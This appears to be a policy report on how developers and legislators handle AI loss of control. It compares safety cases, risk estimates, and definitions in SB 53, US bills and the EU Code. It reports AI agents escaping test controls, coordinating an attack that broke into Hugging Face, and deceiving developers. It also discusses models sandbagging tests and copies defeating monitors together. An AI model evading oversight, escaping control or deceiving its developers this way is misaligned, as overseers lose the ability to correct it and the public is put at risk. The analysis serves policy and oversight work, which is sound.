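Outside reviewers have given the companies' plans low marks. Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies set numerical limits on risk or said what would make them pause development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, had a panel of experts grade eight companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C, but no company got higher than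 a D for its preparations against existential risk. Both reviews predate the rewrites of 2026, and both depend mostly on what companies disclose, so a score can understate or overstate the quality of a developer's safeguards.

### Safety cases

A safety case shifts the burden of proof by requiring the developer to argue that its system is safe, whereas the usual plan depends on whether the developer has found a danger. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to the development and deployment of AI systems.

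For an agent that maintains the developer's own software, the case would start from the limited claim that this agent, with these permissions, will not cause severe harm through sabotage. The developer can support the claim by arguing that the agent is not capable of the sabotage, that it would not attempt it, or that the company would catch and stop it in time. Each argument needs evidence, such as test scores, studies of the agent's behaviour or staged attacks on the monitoring system. An argument from inability is the easiest to make but stops holding soonest, because the next model may be capable of the sabotage. Arguments about what an agent would attempt last longer but have much weaker science behind them. Developers therefore now rely heavily on catching the agent.

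The developer writes the safety case, and a skilled writer can make a bad case look good. METR's example therefore requires both a governance board and an outside organisation to approve the safety case before staff use a model above the AI research threshold. It also has teams try to find flaws in the argument.

Austin Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance, raises a deeper objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate, and Long argues that with advanced AI this immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. In July, for example, OpenAI's tests assumed that the models had no internet connection, but the models found one. An aircraft does not look for ways to leave the conditions its engineers certified it for. Long's argument is a good reason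 to distrust a confident safety case, but less of a reason to do without one, since a developer without a safety case makes the same assumptions and does not write them down.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after a second escape from its controls. The company said that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It stopped short of saying that full safety cases should be required, calling them an "aspirational north star" and doubting that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

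Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, contain it, and watch it closely enough to stop a run before it does harm. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and block the run if this happens too often. They should withhold the model's reasoning text from the automated systems that score it. Otherwise, the model might learn to write reasoning that looks good, and the text would lose its value as evidence.

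The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI has since partly followed them, and now requires an approved safety justification for any task in which a model acts as an agent on its research systems. But OpenAI sets the standard and grants the approval itself. A legislature that accepted OpenAI's account would have to decide who else should read the justification and whether that reader could reject it.

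### A worked estimate

This example uses invented figures to show how a developer might put a number on the remaining risk. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a year, and in 1 session in 100,000 an agent attempts something harmful. Monitoring misses 5% of the attempts, and 1% of the missed attempts cause severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 attempts a year

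10 × 0.05 = 0.5 missed attempts a year

0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 severe events a year

That is one severe event every 200 years on average. If ten companies ran similar operations, it would be one every 20 years.

If the company has underestimated the attempt rate tenfold, so that agents attempt harm in 1 session in 10,000, the expected number of severe events rises to 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years for a single company. A mistake of this size would be easy to make, because the company would need to run some 300,000 realistic test sessions without a single attempt to be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Even then, the estimate would hold only if agents behave in tests as they do elsewhere. If the miss rate and the share of severe cases are also ten times too low, the errors multiply, and the company should expect five severe events a year.

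The average may also not show which possibility contributes most of the risk. Suppose the developer is 99% sure of its original figures but allows a 1% chance that the true attempt rate is a thousand times higher, perhaps because the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The expected number of severe events is then about 0.055 a year, eleven times the first estimate. About nine tenths of that comes from the 1% possibility.

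So far the calculation has treated each attempt as a separate event, but in July about 700 agents took part in one attack. Suppose the ten attempts in a year are a single operation by ten agents, and one alarm stops them all. If monitoring has a 95% chance of catching each agent, independently of the others, the chance that all ten escape notice is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. However, the agents are copies of the same model and may share a method that defeats the monitor. In that case the monitor misses all of them or none, and the chance of missing the whole operation is still 5%, which gives 0.05 missed operations a year.

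The estimate then depends on how much damage a group can do. If a joint operation is no more likely to cause severe harm than a lone attempt, the estimate falls to 0.0005 events a year. If ten cooperating agents cause severe harm half the time, it rises to 0.025, five times the original estimate. Coordination can therefore lower or raise the risk, and a developer cannot tell which by testing one agent at a time.

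### The lack of agreed measures

The hardest problem for any such plan is that developers and governments have not agreed how to measure this risk. There is no standard test for the attempt rate, companies calculate the miss rate differently, and nobody has settled how many severe events a year would be too many. Two developers could therefore both report that they had kept the risk acceptable and mean different things.

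On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the industry agree on limits that developers may cross only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. Altman and Brockman suggest judging how far a model has advanced by using perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests.

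Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but it measures ability and does not directly measure whether a model would evade oversight. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that the values OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

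One reply is that people can create the missing standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards with shared definitions of good evidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers help with practices that could later inform formal standards, though the institute says it does not want to impose requirements. This work is useful, but for now the companies will have a large say in the standards by which others judge them.

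Another reply is that experts can assess a risk without agreeing on a single number, as doctors and accident investigators do. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk from agents inside AI companies. The report combined benchmarks with open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they use agents. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies and that future assessments need clearer rules on what companies must disclose. A regulator that has to treat companies equally will find comparisons hard to avoid.

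The most practical reply is probably to measure the safeguards and leave the risk itself uncertain. In the worked example, halving the share of attempts that monitoring misses halves the number of severe events, whatever the true attempt rate. A developer can estimate that share by staging attacks on its own monitoring, and can also time a shutdown. These figures would be too favourable if real attempts were cleverer than staged ones. But a law could require every developer to report them on the same basis now, while researchers still disagree about the risk itself.

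## How can a statute define loss of control?

A legislature that wants developers to plan for loss of control has to define it now, even though researchers still disagree about how to measure it. The definition determines which risks a developer's plan must cover and which events the developer must report to the authorities. A broad definition adds little to the burden of planning, since the developer only has to think through more scenarios. But it can make reporting much more burdensome, because every event that fits the definition starts a deadline, and a developer that misses the deadline may be fined.

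### Four wordings

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice lists loss of control among four risks that developers who follow the Code must assess. The definitions in California's SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, do not include a separate one for loss of control. The law counts evasion of control as one of the ways a model can create a "catastrophic risk", and it includes "loss of control", without explaining the phrase, in its list of "critical safety incidents". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, borrows much of this wording. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, instead lists seven kinds of behaviour that make up a "loss-of-control scenario".

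| Text | Loss of control as a risk to plan for | Loss of control as an incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No separate item; listed harms and any "serious cybersecurity breach" count |
| SB 53 | Mass harm from a model evading "the control of its frontier developer or user" | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" |
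| FRONTIER Act bill | Mass harm from a model evading "control of such developer or a user of such model" | "Loss of control of such model" |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No plan required | A system "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", or does one of five other things |

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote their definition for federal testers. The Department of Energy would run a seven-year testing programme to collect data on how likely each advanced system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss-of-control scenarios, "scheming behavior", which means deceiving the people in charge, and attempts at either. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part could release its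 system whatever the results.

The department would also have to draw up options for Congress in case "artificial superintelligence" seemed likely to arise. The senators use that term for AI that works autonomously for long stretches, matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, and could modify itself in ways that get around human control. One option they mention is nationalisation. The latest action listed on Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, is the bill's referral to committee on 29 September 2025. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes in January.

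SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill differ by a few words in how they define incidents, and the difference changes what developers must report. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies when someone accesses or copies a model's weights without permission. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act bill includes both kinds of incident without that condition. If an agent escaped, installed itself on a rented server and mined cryptocurrency there for a month without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it under the FRONTIER Act bill, but probably not under SB 53.

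SB 53 also requires a report in two other cases. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, so a loss of control that destroyed $2 billion of property would count even if no one was injured. The second is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", even if no harm results. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the state laws with an earlier draft of the federal bill, describes California, New York and Illinois as all requiring actual harm. That is right about loss of control in California but oversimplifies the state's rule on deception.

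### The harm floor

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill both limit "catastrophic risk" to the risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Without this threshold, a developer might have to plan for every way in which an AI customer service agent could ignore its operator.

In a plan, the floor applies to harm that has not happened yet, so the developer has to judge whether a scenario could get that bad and how likely it is. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but neither text sets a numerical threshold. The worked estimate in the previous section put the expected rate of severe events anywhere from one every 200 years to five a year, depending on assumptions that the company could hardly check. Five a year is obviously material, but one every 200 years may not be, so a developer that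 picks the optimistic assumptions could conclude that it has no catastrophic risk to plan for.

The FRONTIER Act bill doesn't count a fall in the value of shares as a loss of property. If AI agents broke into a bank, causing $200 million in repair costs and a $3 billion fall in the value of its shares, the event would stay below the bill's damage floor. SB 53's definition of property doesn't exclude such losses, so a lawyer could at least argue that the $3 billion counts.

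The EU Code defines systemic risk without a numerical threshold. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. In cases of doubt, developers are supposed to read the list of risks in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm. This approach is harder to game than a number, but it also makes a regulator's judgment harder for developers to predict.

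A law can set a harm threshold for some purposes and not for others. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a developer must report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody, but the Secretary of Commerce may suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk that meets the full test of 50 people or $1 billion. This division seems sensible because an unnecessary suspension could cost a company far more money than an unnecessary report.

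### Behaviour, harm or the ability to intervene

Hawley and Blumenthal define loss of control almost entirely by what the system does. Developers can usually find such behaviour in their records before anyone gets hurt. But the senators' list includes very minor behaviour. If an operator asks for a summary of 100 words and the system writes 130, it has behaved contrary to its instructions. Only the last of the seven items mentions harm. It covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". A lawyer could argue from the word "otherwise" that the other six must involve harm too, but the senators did not write that requirement into the definition.

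SB 53's item on loss of control requires a harm as well as the behaviour. An injury is much easier to prove than a loss of control, although the developer still has to establish that the loss of control caused the injury.

The definition in the EU Code depends on whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. This is closest to what worries researchers, but it is hard to apply, because a developer may not find out that it can't stop a model until it tries. The word "reliably" adds to the difficulty, because the Code does not specify how long a failure must last to count as loss of control. When OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, the company took more than two hours to end the training run, and until then it arguably lacked a reliable way to shut the model down.

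The Code usefully defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers should include patterns of near misses in their reports on serious incidents, but a near miss on its own does not start a reporting deadline. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill goes further and treats a failed attempt at a loss-of-control scenario as an adverse incident in itself.

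### A single incident or a gradual loss

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill both require that the deaths or damage arise from a "single incident". Obernolte and Trahan left this phrase out of their June draft, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, but restored it in July, along with the item on deception.

The boundary between incidents is often unclear. Suppose copies of one agent break into 100 organisations over two weeks and do $20 million of damage at each. The damage totals $2 billion, twice the floor, but if each break-in is a separate incident, every one falls far below it. The agents in the July attack shared a message board and divided up the work, which is a good reason to treat their conduct as one incident. A hundred agents that made the same mistake independently would be a harder case, even though the victims would lose just as much.

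The phrase also excludes slow change. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe pathways ranging from a model rapidly copying itself out of a company to people gradually losing influence. The American floor can cover the rapid end, but the gradual end may involve no incident, however large the eventual harm.

The EU Code has no such requirement, and its drafters mention irreversibility as one sign of a systemic risk. But the definition refers to "a model", so it fits a country that cannot switch off one model better than a country that depends on hundreds of models, any of which it could replace.

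### Whose control counts

The EU wording refers to "humans" in general, SB 53 to the developer "or user", and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to "designers or operators". These groups can want different things, as when a thief steals a model and runs it successfully. A human can still direct and shut down the stolen copy, so under the EU definition this looks like theft and misuse, which other parts of the Code cover. Under SB 53, loss of the developer's control is enough, and the developer has plainly lost control of the copy. But it is unclear whether the model "evaded" that control, since the thief took it.

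The word "or" produces some strange results. Users regularly jailbreak models by writing prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. A jailbroken model follows its user's instructions over its developer's. In the reverse case, a model refuses an operator's request to help with a crime. That is good behaviour, but on a literal reading of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill it is a loss-of-control scenario, because the system has acted contrary to an operator's instruction. The harm floor keeps most such cases out of "catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act bill's incident item has no harm floor and doesn't specify whose control must fail, so it is unclear whether it covers these cases.

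### Five test cases

The table below applies the wordings to five cases. "Plan" shows whether a developer's plan must cover the case, and "report" whether the developer must report it. For SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill, a "yes" under "plan" assumes the case could lead to harm above the floor. The Hawley-Blumenthal column shows only whether the case is an adverse incident, because that bill requires neither a plan nor a report. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The table's answers are interpretations of the wordings, and a court or regulator might disagree with some of them.

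| Case | EU Code | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act bill | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Plan: yes. Report: yes, as a cyberattack | Plan: yes. Report: probably not, as nobody was injured | Plan: yes. Report: probably yes | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer during internal use | Plan: yes. Report: no, unless a listed harm follows | Plan: yes. Report: yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Plan: yes. Report: yes, on the same condition | Yes, as scheming |
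| Someone, or the model itself, copies a model outside the company without permission | Plan: yes. Report: yes | Plan: yes. Report: only after death, injury or catastrophic damage | Plan: yes. Report: yes | Yes if the model copied itself; less clearly if a person did |
| People slowly come to depend on systems that nobody can switch off | Plan: arguably. Report: no, until a listed harm follows | Plan: no. Report: no | Plan: no. Report: almost certainly not | Not as loss of control |
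| A user sets an open-weight model running and leaves it unattended | Plan: yes. Report: only after a listed harm or breach | Plan: yes. Report: only after death, injury or catastrophic damage | Plan: yes. Report: unclear | Only if it exceeds what its designers or operators intended |

SB 53's wording fails most clearly in the Hugging Face case. The loss-of-control item does not apply, because nobody died or was injured. The deception item might apply, since the agents got around OpenAI's controls and some were interested in manipulating evidence. That item excludes conduct during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but the exclusion may not cover this case, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception of the developer. The argument could go either way, so an official would struggle to tell whether the company has broken the law.

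An exclusion for tests can easily be too broad. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that an operator offers to others, and it counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover it. A statute needs some exclusion, because otherwise every successful red-team exercise would require a report, but the exclusion should end when the model leaves the test environment.

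The opposite is true of internal deception, which California and the FRONTIER Act bill require developers to report and the EU Code does not, although the Code covers deception in much more detail. Its glossary describes a model that recognises a test and underperforms on purpose. A developer in Europe must consider such behaviour in its plan, but the Code's reporting deadlines depend on harms such as disruption, breaches and deaths. Under either American text, the developer initially decides whether the deception shows "materially increased" risk, and it holds nearly all the evidence.

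The better definitions of unauthorised copying of a model don't rely on the idea of control. The EU drafters define "(self-)exfiltration" as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised person. A developer can check its access records for this without having to decide who controls the model.

Nearly every definition of loss of control would miss a slow growth in dependence on AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's interview *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"*, one speaker says the most dangerous scenario is losing control so gradually that nobody notices until it is too late. But a report under the FRONTIER Act bill must give the date of the incident, and gradual dependence has no date. The systems may also be doing exactly what their operators want, leaving no misbehaviour to find. The nearest match is in the Hawley-Blumenthal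 bill, which lists "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" separately from loss of control. Lawmakers who worry about gradual dependence would probably do better to commission regular studies of how well hospitals, banks and government offices could manage without their AI systems.

The open-weight case depends mostly on whose control counts. A developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so if only the developer's control counted, every open-weight release would be a loss of control on its first day, which probably nobody intended. If the user's control counts, control isn't lost while the user can still return and stop the model. Neither reading deals well with a user who starts the model, loses interest and forgets about it. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill handle this case better in their planning duties, because "catastrophic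 risk" separately includes cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, whether or not the model evaded anyone.

### Vague terms and early warnings

The main objection to broad definitions is that nobody can enforce them. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a developer has 72 hours to report once it learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and each day of delay can cost up to $1 million. The developer deserves to know what "loss of control" means. American courts can refuse to enforce a penalty when a law is too vague to give fair notice. Even if a court upheld the bill, government lawyers might avoid doubtful cases, and then the developers who read the term most narrowly would benefit most.

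Officials also have no accepted technical definition to rely on. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. This supports critics of vague wording, but it also weakens the case for a short, exact list, since a list of today's warning signs will probably omit some that turn out to matter.

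A very broad definition can also generate so many reports that officials miss the important ones. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a year and depart from an instruction in 1% of them. If a reporting law used the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, this company alone would have 10,000 incidents a year, or about 27 a day. The same definition causes fewer problems in a testing programme, where officials want to count even small departures.

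Narrow definitions are worse, however. None of the known incidents of 2026 caused a reported death or injury, so none would have met SB 53's test for loss of control. The public learned about most of them because developers or victims chose to disclose them. Requiring bodily injury works for an ordinary product, where investigators can learn from the first accident and the manufacturer can fix the remaining units, but it makes little sense for a danger that people may be unable to reverse once it has done serious harm.

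A legislature could avoid much of this conflict by naming concrete events that require a report even if they harm nobody. For example, a model might reach a network its developer had closed to it, disable a monitor, or keep running after an authorised person orders it to stop. A developer can confirm such events from its records and train its staff to recognise them. The FRONTIER Act bill already treats stolen or copied weights this way.

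If such a list requires a report whenever a model gets past a control, a developer with few controls will have little to report. For example, a developer that gives every agent open internet access would never have to report that one had escaped onto the internet. So the law would still need a general definition to cover cases the list misses, and probably a minimum set of controls. The definition could be as broad as the EU's, because developers and officials would have to argue about it only in unusual cases.

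Obernolte and Trahan's bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model. The bill contains no similar instruction for loss of control, although the term matters at least as much. The sponsors still have time to add one, because Trahan outlined revisions on 19 November 2026 and Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text had not appeared. The revisions would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). That power would give developers much more reason to dispute what the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

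## What does the European Union require?

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, already has a power much like the one Trahan wants for the United States. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to order developers of general-purpose models to take corrective measures, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk but does not specify how. The voluntary Code of Practice describes the process in detail.

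### The Act and the Code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires these developers to test their models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The duty to mitigate covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Article 55 doesn't mention loss of control or require a written plan.

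The Act's preamble comes closer. Its wording, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. A developer would struggle to argue that a model nobody can shut down doesn't threaten public safety, so the Act probably covers loss of control. But it would be hard to tell from the Act alone what the developer has to do about it.

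The Code sets out the steps, and a developer that signs can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. Under Article 55, only developers that follow an official European standard get a legal presumption of conformity. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore slightly overstates the benefit of signing when it calls it a "presumption of conformity" and a strong incentive to sign. Signing still has practical advantages, since the Commission has announced stricter checks for companies that stay outside the Code, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025).

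### The dispute over the drafts

Independent experts chaired the drafting, which took nine months. Loss of control was in the text from the first draft of November 2024, which also listed automated AI research and large-scale discrimination as separate risks. The public argument was mostly about which risks developers should have to assess. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had to assess only four in every case: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Most risks to fundamental rights were now left for developers to consider.

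Digital rights groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. They argued that the drafters were making optional what the legislature had required. The Act's text partly supports their argument. Its definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights but not control, and recital 110 mentions bias and disinformation alongside control.

The best argument for the drafters' choice is that, under the same definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants, but it can't evade its developer's monitoring for weeks. This argument is stronger for putting loss of control on the list than for taking discrimination off it, because a more capable model that employers use everywhere could also discriminate on a new scale.

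Companies complained mainly about the burden of the whole process, including outside risk assessments, and much less about loss of control. On 18 July 2025, Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The drafters had already cut some of the burden. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for developers of the most capable models and no longer included performance indicators. The final safety chapter has ten commitments, though some of the 16 may have been rearranged rather than removed. Dropping the indicators probably matters more for loss of control, because they could have given officials common figures to compare.

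The final text is a compromise. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers must compile a wider list of possible risks, from major accidents to harm to democratic processes, and give particular attention to the four specified risks. A developer may conclude after investigating that its model poses none of the wider risks, but it can't remove loss of control, one of the four, from the list in the same way.

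### Who must comply

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, so a developer gains little by making an argument it expects to fail. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer.

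A company that modifies another company's model takes on the duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 10^25 operations. Someone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model using a tiny fraction of that compute, so the original developer has to anticipate such changes before it publishes the weights.

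The chairs the European Commission appointed to draft the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or find other ways to exempt the less advanced models. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, according to METR. If the Commission leaves it there, officials may spend much of their time on models that can do nothing new.

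Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Meta must therefore demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In practice, it must describe its own measures and argue that they are good enough, and the Commission assesses that argument. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much depth and rigour officials will look for, so Meta may end up doing much the same work in a different format.

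Meta has somewhat more freedom over the details because it has not promised to follow the Code's steps, but it has little freedom to ignore loss of control. In announcing the start of enforcement, the Commission named loss of control among the risks that all developers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On that reading, Meta would find it hard to defend an older framework of its own that covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

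The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The amendments that postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, did not change these dates.

### One model, from training to sale

Suppose a signatory is training an agent that can work on software for days without supervision. The company notifies the Commission on 1 March and wants to sell the agent in Europe from 1 June.

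The company must approve its framework, the general plan for all its models, within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the sale. In this case the deadline is 29 March. The company must give the full text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days. The framework must describe the company's tests and safeguards and include an estimate of when the company will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. This forecast could give officials useful warning, although a company may express it as a wide range of dates.

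The company then identifies the risks and writes scenarios for each. The Code lists factors that could make a loss of control more likely, such as a model's ability to evade oversight or recognise when it is being tested, its tendency to resist changes to its goals or collude with other models, and its access to tools or computing power.

In the analysis, the company tests for these abilities and tendencies, using methods that reduce the chance of the model underperforming on purpose. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and generally requires independent outsiders to run tests too. The company must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but it can use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.

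Next the company compares the results with its risk tiers. For loss of control, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, though it may use other criteria for some of the wider risks. It may add limits on how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so a company whose model reaches the top tier must add a higher one. Reaching a tier determines which safeguards the company needs before it can call the risk acceptable, but doesn't automatically stop the project. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests are flawed or its safeguards fail.

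If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed with developing, selling or using the model until it has fixed the problem and repeated the assessment. It might improve the monitor, give the agent fewer permissions, or let only vetted customers use the model at first. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as an example of such staged access. That restriction was mainly meant to stop criminals from using the model for hacking. It does less to prevent loss of control, because a model can also evade its overseers inside the company or at a vetted customer.

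The Code is more specific about protecting a model's weights than about keeping an agent under supervision. The company must keep a register of every device that stores the weights of an unreleased model, encrypt the weights, and limit which people and programs can reach them. It must also treat the model itself as a possible insider threat and run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A company may replace most of these measures with others that serve the same purpose. For supervision, the Code mostly gives examples, such as filtering outputs or making the reasoning text more transparent, and lets the company choose what is appropriate.

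By 1 June, the company has to give the AI Office a model report. The report must justify the decision to proceed and state the conditions under which the justification would fail. It must describe all relevant test results and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would almost never include behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, but the company must also hand over any record that matters to understanding the risk, and officials can request more samples.

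The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the sale begins. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, which is roughly 22 June in this example. It must still submit its justification in an interim report on time. Officials would therefore have the general plan about two months before the sale, but they might not receive the test results until three weeks after customers started using the agent.

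After 1 June, the company monitors how the agent behaves and how people use it. If the agent is one of the company's most capable models, the company usually has to update the report at least every six months. New tools, a near miss or a better test can require an earlier update. The AI Office told signatories at a meeting in July 2026 that data on actual use can inform the risk assessment, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

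The company needs named people in charge throughout. Under the Code, executives who run research or products manage the risk, and others monitor how well they manage it. An executive who monitors them must not also run research or products. Others oversee the whole arrangement and provide assurance that it works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for dividing up these roles, because this part of the Code needed the most clarification. The Code also requires the company to give these people access to the information they need, which is directly relevant to OpenAI's communication failure before the July attack. A company can assign responsibilities clearly and still fail to pass on a warning, but an official who asks for its records would at least know whose job it was.

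### Models that stay inside the company

The example was an easy case because the company wanted to sell its agent. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) says that whether the Act applies to a model that a company only uses internally "remains an open question".

The main argument against coverage is that the Act regulates models placed on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before release. Article 2(6) also exempts models that serve only scientific research and development.

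But Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, which would be strange if the duty began only at the sale. Under recital 97, a company can also place a model on the market without selling it, by building the model into its own AI system and putting that system into service. Some purely internal processes are exempt, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that models with systemic risk do not qualify for this exception. The Commission's FAQ also counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. This is the Commission's view, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

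How much the uncertainty matters depends on what the company does with the model:

- **It uses the model internally, then releases it.** OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A signatory must run lighter tests during development and a full assessment before the sale, so the Code covers this period, though less thoroughly than the period after release.
- **It never releases the model, but uses it to run a service for European customers.** The Commission would probably treat this as placing the model on the market.
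- **It never releases the model and uses it in California to design a successor.** This is the weakest case for coverage. The company could invoke the research exemptions, although designing a commercial product is arguably not purely scientific research. It could also argue that it put nothing into service in the EU.

A model that designs its successor is among the cases that worry researchers most. Officials might first learn about such a model from its successor's model report, in which a signatory must describe how it uses AI to develop other models. By then the signatory may have been using the model internally for months.

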